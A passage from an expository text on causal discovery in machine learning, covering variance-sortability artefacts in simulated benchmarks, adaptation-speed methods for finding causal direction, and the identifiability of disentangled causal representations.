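3. Draw an arrow for every coefficient that is not zero.

All of its information about direction comes from the first step.

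They compared it with NOTEARS, GOLEM and several older methods on random graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables. For each setting they drew 10 graphs and took 1,000 samples from each. They ran every method on each dataset twice, once raw and once *standardised*, with every variable rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. They counted the wrong arrows in each recovered graph and the pairs of variables for which using that graph would lead to a wrong answer about an intervention.

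On raw data, sortnregress performed about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV. On standardised data, its ordering was no better than random, and NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV both performed far worse than before. Some loss was unavoidable in the Gaussian settings, because standardised Gaussian data don't in general identify the whole graph. But the two methods also failed to recover the Markov equivalence class, which such data do identify.

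No method stood out on the real protein data, where most did about as well as a random order or a graph with no arrows. This is consistent with a separate simulation, in which sortnregress beat a random order only when varsortability was above about 0.66.

Variance still reveals causal order in newer simulated data. *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark toolkit for time series, reports an average varsortability of 0.93 among variables measured at the same moment. Sorting by variance scored 0.93 out of 1 on the raw data, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, the time-series counterpart of NOTEARS.

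### How variance may steer the first steps

The table of errors shows which finished graph fits best, but gradient descent never compares finished graphs. Reisach and colleagues therefore examined its first steps. In the example with A and B, both weights start at zero, and the first push on each is proportional to the covariance of A and B, which is 1.5 in either direction. Suppose this step brings both weights to 0.3. The next push on a weight is proportional to the covariance between the supposed cause and the error that remains in the supposed effect:

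- for A → B, 1.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.2
- for B → A, 1.5 − 0.3 × 3.25 = 0.525

The weight in the true direction grows faster. As the penalty on cycles rises, one of the two weights has to shrink to zero, and it tends to be the smaller one. If both variables have variance 1, the two weights grow at the same rate, and the fit doesn't favor either direction.

GOLEM-NV behaves differently because it divides each push by the error variance of the supposed effect. Its first push is therefore 1.5/3.25 = 0.46 for the true arrow and 1.5/1 = 1.5 for the false one. This is consistent with the comparison's otherwise odd finding that GOLEM-NV improved when the data were standardised.

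That match gives the account some support, but Reisach and colleagues only conjecture that the first steps largely determine the final graph. The details depend on the implementation. NOTEARS, for example, chooses its step sizes by a search, and a large first step can change which variable has the larger remaining error.

### What standardising leaves behind

Standardising the variables removes the pattern in their variances but doesn't change their correlations, which still show traces of that pattern. If we extend the example to A → B → C, again with a weight of 1.5 and noise of variance 1, C has variance 8.31. Noise makes up 31% of the variance of B but only 12% of the variance of C, so the correlation is 0.83 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C.

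This suggests a rule for orienting a chain: choose the direction in which the correlations between neighbours rise. Tests of independence cannot do this, because the chain and its reversal are Markov equivalent. On standardised data, Reisach and colleagues found that the rule was right this often:

| Size of weights | 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 73% | 87% | 97% |
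| 0.5 to 0.9 | 62% | 69% | 71% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 56% | 57% | 56% |

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for linear models whose graphs have no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. If the original noise terms have equal variance and every weight has an absolute value above 1, standardised data are enough to determine the direction of all but at most one arrow in each connected part of the graph that independence tests leave undirected.

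Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended the idea from chains to arbitrary graphs. For each variable they computed R², the share of its variance explained by a linear regression on all the other variables. *R²-sortability* is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of variance, and changing the units does not affect it. R² is only a substitute for the share of variance that comes from a variable's causes, which would be ideal for sorting but cannot be computed without knowing the causes. In the three-variable chain, R² is 0.69 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.88 for C. B's value is higher than C's because B has a neighbour on each side to help predict it. In long chains with weights between 0.5 and 2, R² approaches 1 and the relations become almost deterministic.

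They built a second baseline, which sorts by R² and then regresses as before, and tested it on standardised data from 1,000 simulated 20-variable models. When R²-sortability was close to 1, it beat PC, a standard method based on independence tests, and matched or beat a standard search method. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) also reports a clear difference between the two sorting rules. On 10-variable graphs, sorting by variance produced 5.4 wrong arrows on ordinary simulated data and 23.6 when the scales varied. Sorting by R² produced 8.8 when the scales varied, and a random graph produced about 31.

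The protein data have a fairly strong R²-sortability of 0.82. (Their varsortability was 0.65 in this analysis, a little higher than in 2021.) But the R² pattern was of little practical use, since sorting by R² left 14.4 wrong arrows on average, compared with 11.4 for PC and 17 for a graph with no arrows.

### Cleaner simulators

Ormaniec and colleagues proposed changing the simulation to standardise each variable as soon as it is generated, before using it to compute its effects. In this *internally standardised* model, variance cannot build up. A chain with weights of 1.5 has a correlation of 0.83 at every link, however long it is, so the chain-orientation rule cannot orient it. They proved that, for the same loop-free graphs as before with Gaussian noise of equal variance, every graph in the equivalence class can produce the same data with the same weights, so knowing the range of the weights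 no longer helps to distinguish them.

Ormaniec and colleagues found that NOTEARS did best on raw data, as expected, but it also did better on internally standardised data than on data standardised afterwards, although the variances are uninformative in both kinds of standardised data. They attribute this gap to the noise. Standardising afterwards leaves some variables with almost no noise and others with a lot, whereas a squared-error loss is suited to noise with equal variances. To test this explanation, they built data with a varsortability of 0.99 but with noise levels matching one or the other kind of standardised data. NOTEARS again did better with the noise levels of internally standardised data. The loss of varsortability may therefore explain only part of the collapse that Reisach and colleagues reported in 2021.

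Ormaniec and colleagues also tested AVICI, the pretrained transformer that outputs a graph. The public version, which was trained on data standardised after simulation, was more accurate on raw and standardised data than on internally standardised data. They suggest that it may be exploiting the correlation pattern in its training data. That is plausible, but the test can't rule out that AVICI was less accurate simply because the internally standardised data were unfamiliar. Montagna and colleagues saw accuracy fall after other changes of simulator too.

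In 2025 Herman and colleagues compared the standard simulator with five alternatives, including internal standardisation and a new design of their own. NOTEARS scored well above most rivals on the standard data, but its score fell far more than any rival's on every alternative. It scored lowest on data from the generator in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024), where effects tend to vary *less* than their causes.

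Herman and colleagues also argue that a perfectly neutral R² would be unrealistic. A common cause of many variables is easy to reconstruct from its effects, because their separate noise terms partly cancel out. A common effect is harder to predict, because its causes contain no information about its own noise. Real data should therefore show some relation between R² and the graph, although on average it runs slightly against the direction seen in standard simulations.

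All these generators change the weights and the noise. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) identifies another clue in the random graphs themselves. It defines the *relatives* of a variable as everything downstream of the variable or of any of its direct or indirect causes. An effect has all the relatives of its cause and possibly more, so the number of relatives never falls from cause to effect. In the example of the car that won't start, the battery and the starter each have two relatives (the part itself and the car's starting), and the car's starting has three. Counting the variables that correlate with a variable gives an estimate of how many relatives it has.

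Sorting by that estimate worked well on the sparse random graphs that researchers use most, and the clue remained in data from all three of the newer generators that Reisach and colleagues tried. DAGMA, a more recent method in the style of NOTEARS, was competitive only on unstandardised data. Real and realistic graphs varied widely on this measure, from 0.5 (chance level) for the Sachs network to 0.96 for a model of a production line. Reisach and colleagues warn that the risk is especially high for networks trained on simulated graphs, such as CSIvA, because they can learn patterns specific to the graph generator.

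This last pattern is a different kind of leak from the first. They proved that if the number of relatives rises along every arrow, the graph is the only member of its equivalence class, so its independences already identify it. The inference is sound for such a graph, but a benchmark made up almost entirely of these graphs may be unrepresentative.

### Artefact or assumption

In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) ask why researchers treat sortability as a defect. (Weichwald also co-wrote the 2021 paper showing that variances can reveal the causal order in simulated data.) The causal order is identifiable if varsortability is 1, just as it is under more widely accepted assumptions. One of these, that all noise terms in a linear Gaussian model have equal variance, depends on the units of measurement, as varsortability does. They also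 cite evidence that some real data are sortable.

Herman and colleagues argue that varsortability is not a physical property, because the number of causes that come before a variable depends on where the modeller chose to begin. Dropping A from A → B → C makes B the starting point without changing its variance. This shows that a variable's place at the start of a model is no reason to expect it to have a low variance. But B still comes before C, so the argument doesn't rule out systems in which variance increases from cause to effect.

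The evidence from real systems is thin and mixed. Herman and colleagues describe two real time series with known causal relations, one from river flows and one from a laboratory device, and their varsortabilities are at opposite extremes. Measuring variables in the same unit does not justify assuming that effects vary more than their causes, either. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may easily vary less than the cause.

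Sorting by variance can therefore count as causal discovery when there is a reason, independent of the result, to expect variance to grow from cause to effect in the system being studied. A hydrologist who measures flow at several points along a river that gathers tributaries might have such a reason, and the inference would then rest on a causal asymmetry. Users who ran NOTEARS on a raw benchmark had no such reason. They were not told that they were assuming anything about variances, and the only basis for the assumption was the range from which the benchmark's weights were drawn.

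Kugler and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers can only move artefacts around, not eliminate them. They demonstrate the problem with two methods on simulated graphs of 50 variables. DirectLiNGAM uses non-Gaussian noise to find the direction of every edge, and the data met its assumptions. FLOP aims only to find the equivalence class, which can leave some edges without a direction, so they oriented those edges at random. FLOP was more accurate on random graphs, because few edges needed a random direction. DirectLiNGAM was more accurate on simple chains, where independence tests can't determine the direction of any edge.

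## Using speed of adaptation to find the causal direction

Most of the clues so far came from data with a single distribution. The wet season gave a different kind of clue, because it changed one number in the causal description of rain and umbrellas but all three in the backward one. An observer who did not know the causal direction could fit both descriptions before the weather changed, see which one adapted faster afterward, and take that one to be causal.

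*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses speed of adaptation as a training objective for learning causal direction. This approach is attractive because it gets information from changes in the data distribution, which are normally a nuisance in machine learning. Later work has shown that speed of adaptation reveals the causal direction only for certain kinds of change.

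### Two models of one distribution

Let A and B be variables with K possible values each, where A causes B. One model stores the tables P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stores P(B) and P(A | B). Each table is trained separately on a large sample.

Like the two theories of the umbrella table, the models end up describing the same distribution, so they predict new data from it equally well.

Now P(A) changes, while the mechanism that produces B from A stays the same. A table of K probabilities has K − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1. The causal model has to relearn only the K − 1 numbers in P(A). The backward model has to relearn P(B) and, in general, all K rows of P(A | B), for a total of K² − 1 numbers. For K = 10, the causal model relearns 9 numbers and the backward model relearns 99.

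Bengio and colleagues also prove that adaptation tends not to change the causal model's other table, P(B | A). If that table was correct before the change and the true mechanism is the same, it is still the best predictor of B from A, so the average gradient on its entries is zero. Individual samples still change the entries slightly.

### Turning speed into a training signal

The method represents confidence in A → B with a single number g, called the structural parameter. The sigmoid function s(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts g into a probability, so g = 0 gives 50%.

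Training consists of many short episodes. At the start of each one, both models have the tables they learned from the original data. The simulator then draws a new P(A) and gives both models a few samples, and the models update their tables as the samples arrive. A model's likelihood L for the episode is the product of the probabilities it assigned to those samples along the way. A model that adapts faster assigns higher probabilities sooner, so it ends up with a higher L. The quantity to minimise is

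R = −log[ s(g) L(A→B) + (1 − s(g)) L(B→A) ]

To find the gradient, write p for s(g) and M for the expression in square brackets. The derivative of p with respect to g is p(1 − p), which gives

dR/dg = −p(1 − p) [L(A→B) − L(B→A)] / M

By Bayes' rule, q = p L(A→B)/M is the probability of A → B after taking the episode into account, and 1 − q = (1 − p) L(B→A)/M. Substituting these gives −[(1 − p)q − p(1 − q)], which simplifies to p − q. The episode multiplies the odds of A → B by L(A→B)/L(B→A), so it adds D = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A) to the log-odds, which were g. Hence q = s(g + D), and

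dR/dg = s(g) − s(g + D)

For example, suppose g = 0 and the causal model's log-likelihood is higher by D = 2. The gradient is s(0) − s(2) = 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38. A gradient step of size 1 raises g to 0.38, and the probability of A → B goes from 50% to 59%. Each step moves the probability only part of the way to the value a full Bayesian update would give, which here is 88%.

Bengio and colleagues state that repeated steps take the probability to 1 if the average of D is positive, and to 0 otherwise. This is correct when every episode favours the same arrow, but their proof fails to account for episodes that favour different arrows. If D is 3 in half of the episodes and −2 in the other half, its average is 0.5, but the average gradient is zero when the probability is 55%, so the method settles there instead of reaching 1.

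### The original experiments

In the first experiment, Bengio and colleagues drew 100 original distributions with K = 10 and changed P(A) in 100 ways for each, giving 10,000 runs. The causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest during the first 10 to 20 samples and then closed, because with enough data both models learn the new distribution. The episodes therefore have to be short, and in the next experiment each had 20 samples. The probability of A → B rose from 50% to nearly 100% within 500 episodes, both for K = 10 and for K = 100.

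The method also identified the correct causal direction when small neural networks replaced the tables, when B was a random smooth function of A plus noise, and when A and B were linearly related vectors with Gaussian noise.

In a final experiment, the learner saw only mixtures of A and B, not the variables themselves as in the earlier experiments. Bengio and colleagues treated each pair (A, B) as a point in the plane and rotated it by 45 degrees, so that each measured number depended on both variables. An *encoder*, which was another rotation with one adjustable angle, then converted the measurements into two new numbers, U and V. The method compared U → V with V → U as before, but adjusted the encoder's angle as well as g to reduce R.

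If U and V are an even mixture of A and B, neither direction has an advantage after a change in P(A). If the encoder undoes the rotation, one direction has an advantage, and R can be lower. Two angles achieve this, one that recovers A and B in order and one that swaps them (up to a minus sign). In 1,000 rounds of training, the angle converged to the first, and the method picked the matching direction.

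These settings are very small. Each used simulated data with two variables, the encoder had a single adjustable number, and every change was to the cause. Bengio and colleagues describe the work as only a first step.

### The premises

Their hypothesis rests on a short argument:

1. The world consists of separate mechanisms, and a change in conditions usually alters only one or a few of them.
2. After such a change, a model that follows the true arrows has fewer parameters to relearn than other models.
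3. A model with fewer parameters to relearn adapts faster.
4. Therefore the model that adapts fastest is the one that follows the true arrows.

The premise about separate mechanisms is an assumption about the world, and it failed when the city gave out free umbrellas for the wet season. The premise about parameter counts holds when the cause changes, but not always when the effect does. In the umbrella lottery, umbrellas opened on 34% of days whatever the weather, and each description had two numbers to relearn. Bengio and colleagues concede that the advantage would be smaller if P(B | A) changed instead of P(A).

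The step from fewer parameters to faster adaptation looks the most innocent. Bengio and colleagues supported it with a general result that the number of samples needed to train a model grows roughly in line with its number of parameters. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found this justification incomplete. The models adapt by stochastic gradient descent, which takes one small step per sample, and the standard guarantees for that procedure don't usually depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how *far* the parameters have to move. After T steps, the expected error is at most

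(δ/c + cG²) / (2√T)

where c sets the step size and G is a limit on the size of the gradients, which is the same for both models. The remaining term, δ, is the squared distance from the starting parameters to the nearest ones that fit the new distribution. An upper limit on the error need not reflect the actual speed, but in their experiments a larger δ did go with a larger error after 100 steps.

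### Distance on the street

The rain example is small enough to work out these distances by hand. The models store each probability table as a list of scores, and the probability of a value is proportional to e raised to its score. For a table with two outcomes, the scores are plus and minus half the log-odds, so a change of x in the log-odds adds x²/2 to the squared distance.

In the wet season, P(rain) rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and its log-odds rise by 1.25. The causal model's squared distance is therefore 1.25²/2, or 0.78. In the backward model, the log-odds of rain rise by 1.25 both given open umbrellas and given closed umbrellas, because Bayes' rule implies that each observation changes the log-odds of rain by the same amount as before. The backward model therefore has to make the causal model's move twice and also adjust P(umbrellas open).

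| Change | Causal model | Backward model |
|---|---|---|
| Wet season: rain on 60% of days | 0.78 | 2.06 |
| Lottery: umbrellas open on 34% of days | 5.27 | 4.83 |
| Lottery: umbrellas open on 60% of days | 4.99 | 5.40 |

With K values, the backward model has to make the move K times. Le Priol and colleagues use this to prove that, after any change to the cause's distribution, the backward model's squared distance is at least K times the causal model's. The hypothesis therefore has a sound basis for changes of this kind, although the original argument for it was unsound.

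When the change is to the effect, speed of adaptation can favour the wrong model. If the lottery opens umbrellas on the original 34% of days, the backward model needs less adjustment, so speed would favour the theory that umbrellas cause rain. If the lottery opens them on 60% of days, the causal model needs less. On this street, the causal model has the advantage when the lottery's rate is between about 43% and 83%, and the backward model has it otherwise. Le Priol and colleagues prove in general that, when the new distributions of the effect are expressed as scores, those that favour the causal model form a ball around a point that depends on the original distribution, and all those outside the ball favour the backward model.

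They also found a case in which counting parameters gives the wrong prediction. Suppose the effect's mechanism changes for just one value of the cause, as if people changed their umbrella habits only on rainy days. With K = 20, the causal model has 20 scores to update and the backward model has 420, so the causal model should adapt faster. But the two distances are similar in size, and the causal model had no significant advantage in simulations.

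### Dense and sparse priors

Le Priol and colleagues then compared the speeds directly, with K = 20. They drew 100 original distributions from each of two priors. For the *dense prior*, they drew every row of P(B | A) uniformly from all possible rows, as Bengio and colleagues had done. For the *sparse prior*, they drew rows that put most of their probability on a few values. The simulator then replaced the distribution of either the cause or the effect.

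| | Cause changes | Effect changes | Average of five changes to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense prior | Causal model much faster | Backward model faster | Causal model faster |
| Sparse prior | Causal model slightly faster | No consistent winner | No consistent winner |

Under the dense prior, the causal model still does better on a balanced mix of changes to the cause and the effect, because its advantage after changes to the cause is larger than its disadvantage after changes to the effect. Under the sparse prior, changing the effect produces many combinations to which both models assigned almost no probability. The resulting errors are about ten times as large as those after a change to the cause, so they mask the signal from changes to the cause.

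Another problem with the dense prior is that B usually has a flatter distribution than A. The distribution of B is a weighted average of the rows of P(B | A), and averaging many random rows evens them out, whereas the distribution of A is a single random draw. The best possible rule for this simulator is that the variable with the flatter distribution is the effect. This rule is wrong about 40% of the time when K = 2 but only about 0.1% of the time when K = 10. Bengio and colleagues used K = 10, so the direction was already visible in their original data, before anything changed.

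This is a simulation artefact, much like the variances in linear benchmarks. The dense prior explains why the causal model's lead can look so large, but it doesn't explain the whole result. The factor of K holds for every starting distribution, and the causal model kept a slight lead after changes to the cause even under the sparse prior, which makes the two variables statistically alike.

Le Priol and colleagues also studied Gaussian vectors, where which model adapts faster depends partly on the choice of parameters. With one standard set of parameters, the causal model is never farther from its target than the backward model after a change to the cause. That guarantee doesn't hold for the set they used for training. In their simulations, the causal model adapted slightly faster when the cause changed, and the two models adapted equally fast when the effect changed.

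A third variable can also remove the signal entirely. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as gender, that influences both the cause and the effect. When only the distribution of that attribute changes, the two models must move the same distance to adapt, so their speeds cannot be used to tell which of the other two variables is the cause. For changes to the cause or the effect, Lin and colleagues found the same pattern as Le Priol and colleagues.

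### Varying which variable changes

If the answer depends on whether the cause or the effect changes, a natural test is to vary how often each one changes. Schwabe, Lange and colleagues (2025) did this in *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* for pairs of variables with five values each. They used the sparse prior, so that neither variable was more uneven than the other on average, and ran each setting 100 times.

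When nearly all the changes were to the cause, the meta-transfer objective identified the correct causal direction. As the share of changes to the effect grew, it switched to the wrong direction, although the simulated mechanism stayed the same. With an even split, the probability of the true direction never got close to 1, as the gradient formula predicts when episodes favor different directions.

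Schwabe and colleagues also built a deliberately limited model that learns the overall distribution of one variable and ignores the other, so it cannot represent a causal relation. It selects only which variable to predict, and the researchers took the other to be the cause. When most changes were to the cause, this model also gave the right direction.

Schwabe and colleagues prove that, after a change to the cause, the effect's distribution never shifts more than the cause's, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In the wet season, for example, the chance of rain rose by 30 points and the chance of open umbrellas by only 24. As long as nobody disturbs the effect, a method can therefore pick whichever variable shifted more as the cause. A method that succeeds only in this setting may have learned just this rule, in the same way that a method that succeeds only on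 linear benchmarks may just be sorting variables by variance.

One finding by Schwabe and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the earlier analysis by Le Priol and colleagues. With an even split of changes, Schwabe and colleagues found that the probability of the true arrow generally rose as they made the effect's distribution more uneven relative to the cause's. The dense prior makes the effect's distribution more even relative to the cause's, yet Le Priol and colleagues found the causal model ahead with an even split under that prior. The set-ups differ in several ways. For example, Schwabe and colleagues used 5 values instead of 20 and did not restore the original distribution between interventions. Nobody seems to have tested which difference matters.

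### Larger graphs and unknown interventions

The original method compares complete causal hypotheses, and the number of these explodes as variables are added. Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, extended the approach to larger graphs with a method called SDI. It keeps a separate probability for every possible arrow and one small neural network for every variable. It also has to cope with *unknown interventions*, meaning that something has changed one variable's mechanism but nobody says which. Training cycles through three phases:

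1. Draw random graphs according to the current arrow probabilities, and train the networks on observational data. Each network sees only the variables that the drawn graph lists as direct causes.
2. Collect data after an intervention on a random variable. Guess that the target is the variable whose log-likelihood has fallen most, then score a new set of random graphs by how well they predict all the *other* variables.
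3. Raise the probabilities of arrows that appear in the high-scoring graphs, with a penalty for arrows that run both ways between two variables. Undo the intervention and start again.

On the street, the wet season would make the rain network's predictions worse, while the umbrella network would still predict umbrellas well from the rain. SDI would therefore guess that the weather had changed. In the experiments, these guesses were right 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight, compared with 33% and 12.5% for random guessing. Leaving out the guess made the results clearly worse, even with three variables.

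The table gives the number of wrong arrows in the recovered graphs, taking SDI's worst run out of five.

| Graph | Variables | SDI | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sachs | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Chain | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Every pair connected | 13 | 7 | 16 |

The competing method that matched SDI on Asia ran out of memory on the other three graphs. As in the later tests of CSIvA, "Asia" and "Sachs" here mean data simulated from the published networks. On two larger networks, of 37 and 48 variables, Ke and colleagues gave SDI some of the arrows and had it infer the rest. It recovered 37 of the 40 missing arrows in the first and 45 of 50 in the second. These results assume discrete variables, no hidden variables, and temporary interventions on one variable at a time. There is no proof that the true graph is identifiable when the intervention targets are unknown.

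SDI also no longer measures speed of adaptation, because its networks do not adapt to the new data in the second phase. The score depends on which sets of causes still predict well after the change. SDI therefore searches for mechanisms that stay the same, whereas the original method searched for models that recover quickly.

ENCO, a 2022 refinement of SDI, compares predictions of the same variable with and without a given arrow, and leaves out predictions of the variable that the experimenter is disturbing. If the experimenter changes the weather, knowing about the rain helps to predict the umbrellas, which supports rain → umbrellas. If the experimenter sets the umbrellas, knowing about them does not help to predict the rain, which counts against umbrellas → rain. Each kind of experiment either supports the true direction or gives no signal.

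When Schwabe and colleagues ran the same tests on ENCO, it gave the correct direction a probability of almost 1, whatever the share of interventions on the effect. The probability it gave to any causal link existing did fall, reaching 50% when every intervention was on the effect. This is reasonable because such data never show a link between the two variables. However, ENCO's robustness depends on information about which variable was changed.

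More recent work on unknown interventions uses adaptation differently. *MetaCaDI* (2025) learns a single graph from many environments with few samples each. Some of its parameters are shared across all environments, and others are specific to each one. During training, it fits the specific parameters to a handful of samples and measures the error on further samples from the same environment. In a new environment, it freezes the shared parameters, since fitting them to so few samples would probably lead to overfitting. The design assumes that most mechanisms stay the same, and the method does not have to infer anything from how quickly two models adapt.

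### Does the right graph make a network adapt faster?

One can also ask the question in reverse, and see how much a network gains in speed when it already has the right graph. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, tested this on simulated systems of 10 and 20 discrete variables. The task was to predict each variable from the others after an intervention that had not occurred in training. Every model had the same architecture, with one small network per variable, and they differed in which inputs those networks could use and how they trained:

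- Two *monolithic* models used all the other variables as inputs. One of them trained specifically to adapt quickly.
- Four *structured* models used only some of them: the direct causes, the direct effects, both, or the causes according to a graph that the model had learned from data.

Before any adaptation, the structured models generally predicted better than the monolithic ones when training data were scarce, and the gap was wider for larger and sparser graphs. However, the model that used both causes and effects had the best average score, ahead of the one that used only the true causes, because an effect helps predict its cause as long as nobody has intervened on the effect.

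Average scores were misleading when someone had intervened on a variable. Suppose a network predicts rain from clouds and umbrellas, and a film crew opens all the umbrellas. Scherrer and colleagues separately scored predictions of the disturbed variable's direct causes, such as rain in this example. Every model that used non-causal inputs could fail badly on these predictions, while the models restricted to causes kept their accuracy.

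They then let the models adapt to a few samples from the new distribution. The structured models adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones, which tended to overfit. Structured models that used the true causes were only slightly faster than the other structured models. Most of the gain in speed therefore seems to come from giving each network a few relevant inputs, and little from getting the causal direction right. If so, speed is a weak test of direction, because a model with the arrows reversed is also structured.

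The causal models' updates were concentrated in the network for the disturbed variable, while the monolithic models also altered many networks that had been fine before. Scherrer and colleagues used this to speed up adaptation further by updating each network in proportion to how badly it fitted the new data, which helped most when samples were few.

A model needs more than a correct graph. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) analyses linear systems in which a shift adds something to certain variables, and the model has few labelled samples from the new distribution. Someone who knows both the graph and the shifted variables can sometimes narrow the candidates to a single model that remains valid after the shift, which gives a strong guarantee of low error. If either is unknown, many more candidates may remain, and the guarantee weakens.

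### Speed without a change of distribution

Bengio and colleagues noticed in passing that the causal model also learned the *original* data faster, although both models eventually fit it equally well. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) proposes a similar test that needs no change of distribution. It trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and treats the direction learned faster as causal.

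The justification resembles that of the residual test. If Y is a function of X plus independent noise, the forward network's errors approach pure noise. The backward network's errors remain correlated with its input at any finite stage of training, which makes the backward direction harder to learn. The paper presents this as the first theorem showing that training time is a valid signal of causal direction.

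The paper's conclusion that the faster direction is the causal one, stated without qualification, cannot hold for every pair of variables. In the linear Gaussian case, two variables rescaled to variance 1 are interchangeable, so the two networks face identical training problems and neither can be reliably faster. Where the speed test does work, it must be detecting the same causal asymmetry as the residual test, but its measurement also depends on the optimiser and the scale of the data. The paper reports results on the Tübingen pairs and names validation on fuller causal benchmarks as the main remaining step.

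## Separating mechanisms and finding hidden causal variables

Almost every method so far began with a table whose columns were already the right variables. But a photograph contains only pixels, which depend on hidden variables such as the position of an object and the direction of the light. A network has to find these variables before it can work out how they are related. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to do both.

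### Three meanings of "disentangled"

Imagine an album of photographs of a windowsill with a desk lamp and a potted plant. The lamp's angle L varies from photograph to photograph, and the plant bends towards the light, so its lean P depends on L:

P := 0.6L + 0.8N

N is independent noise that represents everything else that bends the stem. In suitable units, L and N are Gaussian with variance 1. P then also has variance 1, and its correlation with L is 0.6. Most pixels depend on both L and P.

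A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *representation*. Loosely, a representation is *disentangled* if each number, or coordinate, responds to just one of the factors behind the image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that no formal definition is widely accepted. Part of the trouble is that "factor" can mean several things:

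- *Statistically independent factors* carry no information about each other. L and N qualify, but L and P do not.
- *Causal variables* are the quantities that someone could intervene on, here L and P. They may depend on one another.
- *Mechanisms* here include how the stem responds to light and how light produces shading. A network that had learned the shading rule as a separate part could reuse it on photographs of a teapot.

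A search for independent factors can therefore miss the causal variables, because L and N describe the photographs as completely as L and P do.

### Experts that compete for images

Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues tried to learn mechanisms as separate modules in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017). They took handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, left half of them unchanged, and applied one of ten transformations to each of the rest: a four-pixel shift in one of eight directions, an inversion of black and white, or added noise. The learner received both halves, but no labels for the transformations and no original versions of the transformed digits.

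The learner consisted of ten small networks, called experts, and a *discriminator*, a network that scores how much an image looks like an untouched digit. Each training step went as follows:

1. Give 32 transformed digits to every expert.
2. Score all the outputs with the discriminator.
3. For each digit, adjust only the expert with the highest score, so that its output would score higher still.
4. Train the discriminator to score untouched digits high and the experts' outputs low.

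An expert that happens to be slightly better at removing noise wins more noisy digits, so it gets more training in removing noise. That training doesn't help it undo shifts, so other experts handle those.

In 7 of 10 runs, each expert learned to undo one transformation. In the other three, one expert learned to undo two and another learned to undo none. An ordinary digit classifier was right on 40% of the transformed digits, but on almost 99% after the experts had processed them, about the same as on untouched digits. Parascandolo and colleagues tested transfer on letters from other alphabets, which the experts were not trained on. Each expert applied the same operation to the letters as to the digits. Three experts applied in sequence could also undo three combined transformations, if the researchers chose the right experts.

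Success depended on the experts' initial weights. The experts began by returning every image almost unchanged. When they started from random weights instead, only one run in ten went reasonably well, because one expert often won many kinds of image early on and the others never caught up.

The experiment is good evidence that competition can produce reusable modules. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) says it shows that learning *causal* models with independent mechanisms helps with transfer. That reading is generous, because the experiment involved no causal graph and the transformations were separate because the researchers had applied them separately. A program that sorted images by type of damage and learned a repair for each type would pass the same tests. The number of mechanisms is also partly a matter of choice. The researchers counted the eight shifts as eight mechanisms, but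 they could equally be one mechanism with an adjustable direction, and when there were only six experts, one handled three of the leftward shifts.

Parascandolo and colleagues left mechanisms that act at the same time, such as lighting and position in a portrait, for future work. But photographs normally involve several mechanisms acting at once.

### Why images alone are not enough

Replace the plant with a vase that someone places at random along the sill. Its position V is independent of the lamp's angle L, and both are Gaussian with variance 1. Now define two new quantities:

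A = (V + L)/√2  and  B = (V − L)/√2

A and B also have variance 1 and are independent of each other. On a graph of V against L, the points form a round cloud, and switching to A and B rotates the cloud by 45 degrees, which leaves its shape the same. A program that converted A and B back to V and L and then generated photographs would produce each photograph as often as a program that started from V and L. Moving the lamp changes both A and B, but no number of photographs is enough to identify V and L rather than A and B as the underlying variables.

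Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every factor into every coordinate while leaving the distribution unchanged. This is true even if rotating the factors would change their distribution. If the factors are uniformly distributed, for example, one can transform each into a Gaussian, rotate, and transform the results back into uniform distributions.

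The theorem doesn't rule out that real images have some structure that steers networks towards the right factors. "Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested this with more than 12,000 models, trained using six methods on seven image datasets. Each method was a version of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them, with an added penalty to encourage disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Researchers without labels had no reliable way to tell which runs had gone well. Settings chosen on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another only 59% of the time.

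### How interventions break the tie

In the meta-transfer experiment with rotated variables, a change in the data distribution resolved the same ambiguity. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) worked out more generally when several datasets, or environments, are enough to resolve it.

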